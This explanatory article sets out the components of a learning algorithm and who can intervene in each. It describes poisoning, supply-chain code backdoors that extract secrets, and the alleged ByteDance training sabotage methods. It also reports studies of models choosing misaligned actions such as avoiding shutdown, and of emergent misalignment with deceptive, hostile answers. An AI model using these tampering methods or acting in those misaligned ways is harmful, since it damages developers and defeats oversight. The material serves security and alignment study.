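# Where designers and attackers can intervene in a learning algorithm

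## What are the parts of a learning algorithm?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that produces a program from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rules by hand. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots are all made this way. Textbooks commonly split the procedure into the data, a model (a function with adjustable numbers that turns inputs into outputs), a loss function (a formula that scores how wrong the model's outputs are) and an optimiser (the procedure that changes the adjustable numbers to lower the score). People choose each of these parts, so each is an intervention point, a place where a deliberate change alters what the program does. A company that filters its training text and an attacker who slips altered pictures into a public dataset both intervene in the data, but they have very different access to the rest of the process.

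*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of detecting a wake word, such as the "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" that switches on a voice assistant. A microphone records roughly 44,000 numbers a second, and no one knows how to write a rule that reliably detects the wake word from them. But people can listen to recordings and label them. So an engineer writes a flexible program whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and an algorithm looks for values that make the program's answers match the labels. The model's architecture is the design that fixes how the parameters combine with the input. Training usually starts from random parameter values, the initialisation, at which the program does nothing useful.

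The score people care about is often hard for an algorithm to lower directly. For a classifier, the natural score is the error rate, the share of wrong answers. But a small change to one parameter usually changes no answers, so the error rate can't be used to decide which way to adjust it. Engineers therefore train on a substitute loss that changes smoothly, most commonly the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They may also add a regulariser, a term that favours some solutions over others, such as a penalty on large weights.

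### Three components or four

Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, describes the thousands of existing learning algorithms as combinations of three components. Representation is the formal language in which the learner expresses classifiers, and it determines which classifiers the learner can produce. Evaluation is the function that distinguishes good classifiers from bad ones. Optimisation is the search for the highest-scoring classifier in the language. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of their deep learning textbook, list four parts: a dataset, a cost function (the loss over the whole dataset, plus any regulariser), an optimisation procedure and a model.

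Three of the four parts match Domingos's list under other names. He leaves out the dataset because he defines a learner as something that takes in a training set and puts out a classifier, which makes the data an input to the learner and not a part of it. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe the algorithm as it is run on particular examples, and they say that linear regression "combines" a dataset with the other parts. Both lists are correct, but the longer one is more useful for working out who can shape the result, since a person who can change only the examples can still change the classifier.

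*Anatomy of a Learning Algorithm*, a statistics handout from the University of Wisconsin, divides a learning algorithm differently, into a loss for one example, a cost over all the examples and a routine that minimises the cost. The model is part of the loss formula. According to a footnote to the handout's table of algorithms, the nearest-neighbour method does not easily fit this division. That method stores the training examples and answers a new question by looking up the most similar ones, so its data and its model are nearly the same thing. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville claim that designers can replace each ingredient "mostly independently" of the others, but there are exceptions. Decision trees, for example, need special optimisers because their cost functions have flat regions, where a method that follows the slope gets no guidance.

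### Training as minimisation

Write $\theta$ for all the parameters together, and $L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$ for the loss on one example with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$. With $m$ examples, training tries to make the average loss small:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

A regulariser adds a penalty such as $\lambda\,\theta^\top\theta$, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets the penalty's strength.

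The gradient of $J$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change, so a small step against it lowers the loss. Computing it exactly means going through all $m$ examples for a single step, which takes far too long when $m$ runs to billions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample $B$ of $m'$ examples, called a batch:

$$g = \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i, \theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\, g$$

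Here $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The amount of computation in a step depends on the size of the batch, not the size of the dataset. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

The learning rate, the batch size and $\lambda$ are hyperparameters, settings that people fix and the algorithm does not learn. The size of the network is a hyperparameter of the model, $\lambda$ of the loss, and the learning rate of the optimiser. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain that the algorithm should not set all of them from the training examples, because it would always pick the most flexible model and the weakest penalty, which fit those examples best. Designers instead hold back some of the examples from training, typically about a fifth, and choose the settings that do best on those.

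Large systems use more elaborate update rules than plain SGD, sometimes several at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek updated most of the network with a rule called Muon, because it converged faster and more stably, and kept an older rule, AdamW, for a few parts such as the layers that turn text into numbers and back. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company froze nearly all of the part that reads images until late in the first round of training, then updated it with a smaller learning rate than the rest of the network. The optimiser in such a system is a set of decisions about which weights to update, when, and by how much.

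### A worked example

Take the smallest model there is, $f(x) = wx$, with a single parameter $w$. The data are the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the loss is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's output and the correct one:

$$J(w) = \frac{(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2 + (3w-6)^2}{3} = \frac{14}{3}(w-2)^2$$

This problem has an exact solution. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w$ as the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$. Here that is (2 + 8 + 18)/(1 + 4 + 9) = 28/14 = 2. At $w = 2$ the loss is zero.

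Gradient descent approaches the same value of $w$ in steps. The gradient is $\frac{28}{3}(w - 2)$. If $w$ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.05, and every step uses all three examples (a full batch), the first gradient is −18.67 and the first step moves $w$ to 0.05 × 18.67 = 0.93. The gradient there is −9.96, so the second step moves $w$ to 1.43. The loss falls from 18.67 to 5.31 to 1.51 over these two steps. Each step leaves 53% of the previous distance to 2, and after ten steps $w$ is 1.996.

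Smaller batches make the path uneven. If the first batch holds only the example (1, 2), the first step goes to 0.2; if it holds only (3, 6), the step goes to 1.8. Because $w = 2$ fits all three examples, the order here affects only the path. A learning rate that is too high can prevent training from reaching $w = 2$ at all. At 0.25, the first step overshoots to 4.67, the second swings back to −1.56, and the loss grows without limit, although the data, model and loss function are unchanged.

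Small changes to the example show what each part settles.

The model determines what the algorithm can learn. $f(x) = wx$ can represent only straight lines through the origin. If the data had followed the rule "double it and add one", no amount of training would have found it, and the best available $w$ would have been 2.43, which gives the wrong output for all three examples.

The loss and the data together rank the candidates that the model allows. Changing the last label from 6 to 9 moves the best $w$ under squared error from 2 to 2.64. Keeping the original labels but adding the penalty $w^2$ ($\lambda = 1$) lowers the best $w$ from 2 to 1.65, even though the data contain no error, because the penalty favors a smaller $w$ at the expense of fit.

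The optimiser and the starting point together determine which candidate is picked, and it is usually not the best one. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out that for complicated models, the search in practice only finds a function that lowers the training error a good deal. Domingos notes that when several candidates tie for best, the choice of optimiser helps determine which one is picked. For example, if the label is 9 and the loss is the average absolute gap instead of the average squared gap, every $w$ between 2 and 3 has the same loss. Gradient descent stops near 2 if it starts from 0, and near 3 if it starts from 5. Large networks have a vast number of such ties.

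### Why data alone never determine the answer

The three pairs in the example fit $y = 2x$, but they fit $y = 2x + c(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ equally well for any number $c$, because the added term is zero at $x = 1$, 2 and 3. At $x = 4$ this formula gives $8 + 6c$, which can be any number. The prediction in the example is 8 only because of the decision to use $f(x) = wx$.

Domingos illustrates this with the task of learning a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no variables from a million examples. The answers for $2^{100} - 10^6$ of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs are unknown, and without further assumptions no learner can beat flipping a coin on them. The "no free lunch" theorems make this precise. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner has the same average accuracy, 50%, on unseen examples when the average runs over all possible two-class problems. This is because, for any input outside the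 training set, exactly half of the labellings that agree with the training data give it a "yes" and half a "no", so whatever the learner answers is right for half of them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give a second version that doesn't use an average, in which every learner has some task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether all problems should count equally in the average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object that counting all problems as equally likely already assumes that the training data are no evidence about unseen cases. Under that assumption, labels would be random and could not be compressed. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels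 of standard image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, far below the size that random labels would need. They also reshaped tables about ad clicks and airline delays into "images" and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, even though the data had no spatial structure. Language models with random weights also gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones.

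So the theorems do not show that every problem needs its own specially built learner, a common reading that Goldblum and colleagues make a good case against. But their evidence does not change the basic point that a learner does well across many problems because of a preference for simple solutions. That preference comes from the model and the training procedure, not from the examples. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias.

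Designers can deliberately strengthen a learning algorithm's preference for some solutions over others. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville generated points from a quadratic curve and fitted them with a degree-9 polynomial, which has more parameters than there were points. The polynomial passed through every point but had a deep valley between two of them that the true curve lacks. With the same data and model, adding a moderate penalty on large weights recovered roughly the right shape, while a very heavy penalty flattened the polynomial into a constant.

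### The rounds of training a language model

A language model goes through this process several times. Developers use the final weights from one round as the initialisation for the next, and change the data and often the loss.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and in the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) the quantity to maximise is

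$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

With the sign flipped, this is the negative log-likelihood again, and the labels come from the text itself. A model at this stage has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to follow instructions. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on prompts paired with good answers.

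Qualities such as politeness and harmlessness are hard to teach with example answers, because there is no single correct answer for the model to copy. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and its predictions become the reward. The French company Mistral used a variant, described in *Ministral 3* (2026). After fine-tuning, it drew two answers per prompt from the current model, had a reward model rank them, and trained directly on the ranking. Mistral reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than fine-tuning alone or the same method with a fixed set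 of comparisons.

Each round starts from existing weights, so the rounds form a family tree. *Olmo 3* (2025), which published its data and intermediate weights along with the finished models, trained a base model and then developed a step-by-step reasoning model, Think, from it. It also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so that researchers could study how the pretraining data affect that round. Fine-tuning of the small Instruct model began from Think's fine-tuned weights. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how language models choose between gambles, fitted a model of risky choice to these successive sets of weights. It found no systematic shift from the later rounds, which is consistent with the idea that Think and Instruct diverged mainly in fine-tuning. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence covers only one kind of behaviour in one family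 of models.

Each round of training has its own data, but different rounds can use the same loss. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining, a middle round on curated text ("midtraining") and supervised fine-tuning all minimise the same negative log-likelihood on different data. It also shows that when the reward is simply right or wrong, one form of reinforcement learning amounts to fitting the model to its own correct answers. In the paper's system, the model attempts a problem $N$ times. Wrong attempts get a weight of zero, and right ones get a weight of one divided by the share that were right, so with two correct answers out of eight, each correct answer counts four times. The loss is then the same negative log-likelihood, and the difference between rounds is in the data.

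They then mixed the sources, which are usually used in sequence, and got higher accuracy on reasoning puzzles for the same amount of computation. The test model had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the gain may not carry over to large systems. The mathematics does not depend on model size, but it covers only some reward schemes.

In the reinforcement learning round, the model also writes its own training data, so the data are no longer a fixed collection. If it never solves a problem, that problem contributes nothing to the update. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average and gets sixteen tries, it has about a 15% chance of producing even one correct answer to learn from. The weights from the earlier rounds therefore determine much of the data available to the later round.

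## Who can reach which part of the training pipeline?

Each part of the training process is open to different people. Someone who publishes a web page can change the data of a future language model but not its loss function, while an engineer at the company that trains the model can often change both. Security researchers set out such differences in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attackers by their access. Their list includes people who can influence training data, people who supply fine-tuning data or add-on weights, suppliers who can tamper with model files and software packages, and insiders. Six common roles compare like this:

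| Role | Can change | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of web text | Text that a developer's crawler may collect | Nothing of the training run; later, the finished model's answers, if the public can use it |
| Data labeller | Labels, model answers, or choices between two answers | The examples on their own screen and the marking instructions |
| Contributor to open-source training code | Whatever the code handles: loss, optimiser, data order, random numbers, architecture | The code, but not the data or weights of those who run it |
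| Cloud or storage provider | Stored data, saved weights and the software on the machines | Anything the customer leaves unencrypted |
| Outsourced trainer | Every part | Every part, while the customer may see only the finished model |
| Employee | Whatever their account permits | The same, plus the team's discussion of faults |

In practice, contracts, encryption and account permissions restrict access further than these entries show. The entries for labellers and cloud providers are based on what their work involves, not on documented attacks.

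The web publisher has more control than the table suggests, because in pretraining whoever writes the text also writes the labels. With a picture classifier, the publisher supplies the picture and someone else usually labels it. Labellers can also affect more than one part of the pipeline. When they compare answers to train a reward model, their choices are data in that round, but they help set the score that the language model is trained to maximize in the next one.

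Users can also reach the training pipeline when a system keeps learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, less than 24 hours after releasing it in 2016.

### How NIST classifies attacks

The most widely used vocabulary for such attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It then classifies each attack by the stage of learning it targets and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

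Attacks happen either during training, as in poisoning, or at deployment, as in evasion, where someone alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong.

The attacker's goal is the kind of damage they want to cause. An availability breakdown keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data, the weights or the architecture. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's limits on harmful uses.

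Capability is the closest match to the table of roles. For predictive AI there are six entries:

- Training data control: inserting or altering some of the training examples.
- Model control: changing the parameters, either directly or by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model.
- Testing data control: altering the inputs that the finished model receives.
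- Label limit: a restriction more than a power. It describes an attacker who can alter examples but not their labels, such as someone who submits files to a malware-scanning service that does its own labelling.
- Source code control: changing the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator and any third-party libraries.
- Query access: sending inputs to the model and reading its answers.

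Attacks range from white-box, where the attacker knows the data, architecture and hyperparameters, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. Grey-box attacks fall in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to test how a system performs in the worst case.

An attack may need several capabilities. A backdoor attacker, for example, normally needs to control some training data to plant the trigger, and must then be able to include the trigger in a later input. Vassilev and colleagues note that control of the source code can replace control of the training data, particularly when the model's owner has outsourced the training.

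### NIST's categories and the parts of the algorithm

A classification by component puts the same interventions in different places.

| Intervention | In NIST's terms | Part it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training set | Data poisoning | Data |
| A network structure that reacts to a trigger | Backdoor poisoning | Model |
| An altered loss formula | Source code control | Loss |
| A reversed optimiser step | Source code control | Optimiser |
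| Rigged random numbers in dropout, a regulariser that switches off random parts of the network during training | Supply-chain model poisoning | Regulariser, through its randomness |
| An altered input to a finished model | Evasion | None |
| Repeated queries that reveal training data | Privacy compromise | None |

The component view describes what happens inside a training run more precisely than NIST's scheme. NIST classifies both changes to the loss and changes to the optimiser as source code control, although they affect the model differently and an engineer would look for them in different places. The dropout attack falls under model poisoning, even though the attacker never edits a weight. The component view also covers designers, such as a company that filters its own training text, whereas NIST's scheme classifies only attacks.

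But a list of parts doesn't cover the last two rows of the table, since nobody touches the training process in either case. It also leaves out the attacker's motive and knowledge. The same few altered examples could ruin a spam filter or plant a backdoor, and a defender who knows only that the data changed can't tell which test would reveal the damage. NIST's categories are more useful for deciding whom to guard against, while the list of parts is more useful for working out what a given person could have done to a model.

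Neither scheme handles ordinary computer crime very well. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity, and insiders often attack through those platforms.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had planted code in its training machines. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance then confirmed it had dismissed the intern in August for interfering with the training of models. He had worked on its commercial technology team, not in its AI Lab. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

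The largest figures were rumours. The posts put the damage at up to $10 million. In a statement, ByteDance described claims of 8,000 GPUs (the processors used for training) and losses in the tens of millions of dollars as "seriously exaggerated", but gave no figure of its own.

According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, an internal notice on 5 November alleged that the intern had written and altered code to attack his team's training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared out resources. ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, later that month in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. It sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

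The court found that Tian had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away his intern wages, but it rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan tort claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026).

Tian admits to part of it. In an October 2026 podcast, he said that another intern had been taking resources and stopping other people's programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He said he had GPT write a program that stalled or stopped that intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. He denies interfering with anyone else's experiments and rejects the word "poisoning".

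Former colleagues, several of them by name, published a very different account that same day. They say the sabotage ran from March to the end of July and hit two projects, first LlamaGen, which used at most 100 GPUs, and then Goku, a much larger video-generation project. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese business site Huxiu, sets out the changes they allege, which reach almost every part of the algorithm:

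- Model: noise in the weights of the text encoder, the component that turns a written prompt into numbers, which LlamaGen relied on in training.
- Optimiser: code that moved the parameters towards higher loss, and code that doubled the size of each step.
- Data order: a shuffle that depended on the current time, so that engineers couldn't replay a faulty run exactly.
- Coordination: a small random chance that one machine would skip synchronising with the others, which froze the whole job.

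Tampering that doubles the step can ruin one training run and help another, which makes such faults hard to diagnose. In the earlier worked example, a learning rate of 0.125 would have worked well, and doubling it gives the 0.25 that made training fail. But doubling the rate of 0.05 would have made training faster.

The colleagues say the team took the failures for the random faults common in large training runs. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the jobs in shifts, and Tian allegedly sat in on the meetings about the failures. On 30 July somebody noticed that the source code of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training, had been changed on one machine. Only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to it. Tian said he had just been studying the code. The next day the team found files in his directory that they believed explained the failures.

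These claims are more detailed than ByteDance's, but they come from one side of a dispute. Phoenix's reporters found that the witnesses' public profiles fitted the account, which supports the claim that they were there but not what they said each file did. The ruling for breach of contract doesn't settle the technical questions either. However, ByteDance's notice, Tian's podcast and the colleagues' page all describe someone with ordinary access to a shared research cluster deliberately disrupting a colleague's training jobs.

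That access depended on a person's work, not their job title. 虎嗅网 describes a team where interns led major projects and anyone running a large training job needed to log in to the machines and modify libraries. The colleagues said members of the group could also read and write one another's files, which saved copying terabytes of data. The company's security staff watched for outside intruders and leaks, not for researchers disrupting one another's experiments.

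An insider can do serious damage with much less skill. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, reports that an engineer in Beijing logged in to an old server cluster in September 2024, when his department no longer had the right to use it, and ordered the deletion of another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours and destroyed 89 terabytes, including training material and models under development. He said he had thought the data were no longer needed, but prosecutors said he was making room to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

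### Access through code

Most teams get training code from outside, so a stranger can have some of the access that Tian had. People who share a model on a public site often publish both its weights and the code that defines its architecture, and anyone who wants to use the model may have to run that code. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, required users to run such code. They also cite a larger study that counted more than 45,000 repositories on five platforms with model code that runs automatically. None of the five platforms isolates that code from the user's system.

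Li and colleagues tested whether a malicious model publisher could steal secrets from a company's private training data. In their scenario, a company downloads a model and fine-tunes it offline on private text that contains passwords or account keys. The publisher can't see the text, the training scripts or the machines. But the model's code runs on every example, and hidden logic in it picks out strings that look like secrets and gives the model extra training on them. When the company later puts the model online, the publisher recovers the secrets by prompting it in a prearranged way. In the main tests, on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time, counting only exact copies.

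The result depends on the company letting outsiders query the finished model, which a firm that uses its model only internally would not do. Still, it undermines the common belief that training on one's own machines keeps the data private. It also shows a limit of the table of roles, because the publisher supplied only a model, yet the model's code added training examples and changed the gradient, which gave the publisher control of several parts of the pipeline. NIST's diagram for predictive AI links privacy attacks only to query access, but this attack also needs control of code that runs during training.

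Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before the team accepts it, is the usual check on whoever writes the code. Increasingly, a model writes it. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and not specific to training code. When a model writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it, and there is no human author to ask why a line is there. Anyone who can influence the model, through its training data or the text it reads while it works, can also indirectly influence the code it writes.

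Review also misses code that a team runs but doesn't merge, a gap that existed before models wrote any code. According to Tian's former colleagues, the altered PyTorch files were in the software installed on a training machine. In Li and colleagues' scenario, the malicious code arrives with a download. Neither would normally go through the team's own review.

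## What can designers change by choosing the training data?

Developers can change a model's behaviour by choosing its training data, without changing the architecture, the loss or the optimiser. They can remove examples, add examples, or change the text around existing ones. All three change the training gradient, which is a sum with one term for each example. Removing an example deletes its term, and adding one inserts a term. Changing the context replaces the input $x_i$ but keeps the target output $y_i$, so the example's term pushes the parameters in a different direction. Attackers who poison a dataset change the gradient in the same ways.

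The earlier worked example shows all three. With the wrong label 9 on the third pair, the best $w$ was 2.64. Deleting that pair brings $w$ back to 2, and adding a second copy of it raises $w$ to 2.78. To change the context, the model needs a second input, $c$, which is 1 for the mislabelled pair and 0 for the other two, and a second parameter, $v$, so that $f(x, c) = wx + vc$. Training then gives $w = 2$ and $v = 3$, which fits all three pairs exactly. The model now doubles its input when $c$ is 0, as it would without the wrong label, and adds the error stored in $v$ only when $c$ is 1.

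A language model has no separate parameter for context, so its training never separates things this neatly. The terms also affect one another over a long training run, because the algorithm computes each gradient at parameters that earlier examples have changed.

### Removing examples

If no training document contains a fact, no term in the sum pushes the model towards it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving out documents could keep dangerous biology out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Its stand-in for the dangerous material was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts.

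They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A language model listed 6,178 technical terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.4% of those in the smaller, higher-quality corpus used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the main corpus the same way, but in the smaller corpus it passed flagged documents to a small classifier that kept about half of them. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total.

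| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat stand-in, four answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat stand-in, answers not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on the biology tests, and the filtered models scored about the same when they couldn't see the answer choices. When they could see the choices, they scored nine or ten points above guessing, but some of that may be test-taking skill. In the original benchmark, for example, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but this may not have removed every such shortcut.

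The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and their resistance lasted more than ten times longer than that of models protected only after pretraining. One of those later protections, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on the unwanted topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text alone quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. A likely reason is that circuit breaking leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, where a little training can recover it, while a filtered model has to learn the subject.

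The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and use the facts that filtering had removed. Circuit breaking weakened this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering therefore protects least when the model can search the web, although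 the user could usually search too.

### Does filtering remove useful knowledge?

Filtering training data with a list of flagged terms also removes some useful documents. The published sample of terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly". When O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on a mix of documents that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were the kind they wanted to remove.

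Filtering barely changed the general scores. The strong filter lowered the average by half a point. The weak filter raised it by nearly two points, but almost all of that gain came from one test of predicting a passage's last word, so it was probably due to chance rather than filtering. These results are good evidence that filtering does not make a model worse in general.

The benchmark results are much weaker evidence about specialists. A model that gets 45% on MMLU has little expert knowledge to lose, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. The lower biology score also partly reflects a loss of useful knowledge. For example, one WMDP-Bio question is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently, which a gene therapist needs to know. Their better answer relies on the fact that a filtered model can still use information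 supplied in its prompt. A company that runs the model on its own servers can therefore give vetted researchers a version that looks up the missing material. That option doesn't exist for open-weight models, where the case for filtering is strongest.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering toxic text out of pretraining data sometimes made models easier to attack. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact and can come from almost anywhere in the data.

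### Adding examples

Each added document puts one more term in the sum, so when there is little existing text on a topic, a small share of new text can outweigh it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied this to what models read about AI. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and when the text describes an AI assistant, the model continues it the way such stories usually go. If most of those stories show AI systems deceiving people, the model may answer deceptively too. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what the developers intended.

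One study compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the AI-related text in their training data. The first was trained on an ordinary web corpus, and the second on the same corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. These documents were written as news stories, lectures, research papers and science fiction. In each one, an AI system chooses between two options and has reasons for rejecting the other.

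The test had 4,174 questions, which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety articles and textbooks. Each question offers two actions, and the misaligned one would help almost any system with goals of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each direction. Tice and colleagues held out the other 1,503 questions to check whether the effect spread.

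| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad examples or filtering. The results in the second column make it unlikely that the model just memorised answers. However, one model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so they resemble each other more than real situations would.

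Tice and colleagues then put all the models through the same later training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then training on 270,000 ranked pairs of answers. After this training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%, narrowing the gap from 36 points to 25. The model with bad examples did better than the ordinary one, possibly because heavy exposure made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

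The added text didn't need to be there from the start of pretraining. When the good examples appeared only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after all the later training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to a model it already has.

The average score on seven ability benchmarks also fell, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. When the good examples were included throughout training, scores on two of the reasoning tests fell by 11 points each. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so there was only one run of each kind, and it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

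It is less certain that the effect lasts. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which leading developers now rely on heavily. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Tomek Korbak and colleagues in which such effects often did not survive further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

### Narrow data with broad effects

A designer's choice of training data can also change a model's behavior on subjects the examples don't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed hostility to humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect was much weaker when the training conversations gave an educational reason for the insecure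 code.

Harmless examples can produce the same broad effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning a model to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A matching dataset of popular tastes did not produce it. A filter that looks for dangerous text would not have caught the dataset of unusual tastes.

The sum of gradients helps explain this, because every term changes the same parameters. A step that makes insecure code more likely also changes the model's answers about everything else, and the change that fits thousands of such examples at once may be a general one, such as giving the assistant a different character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some direct support for this, since the shifts in the model's internal activity on the training questions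 overlapped to a moderate or high degree with the shifts on unrelated test questions. The effect varied across questions, and the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores on them afterwards, so the same dataset may affect different starting models differently. Changing the learning rate schedule did not make the model better behaved without also making it fit the narrow data less well.

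### Keeping the examples and changing the context

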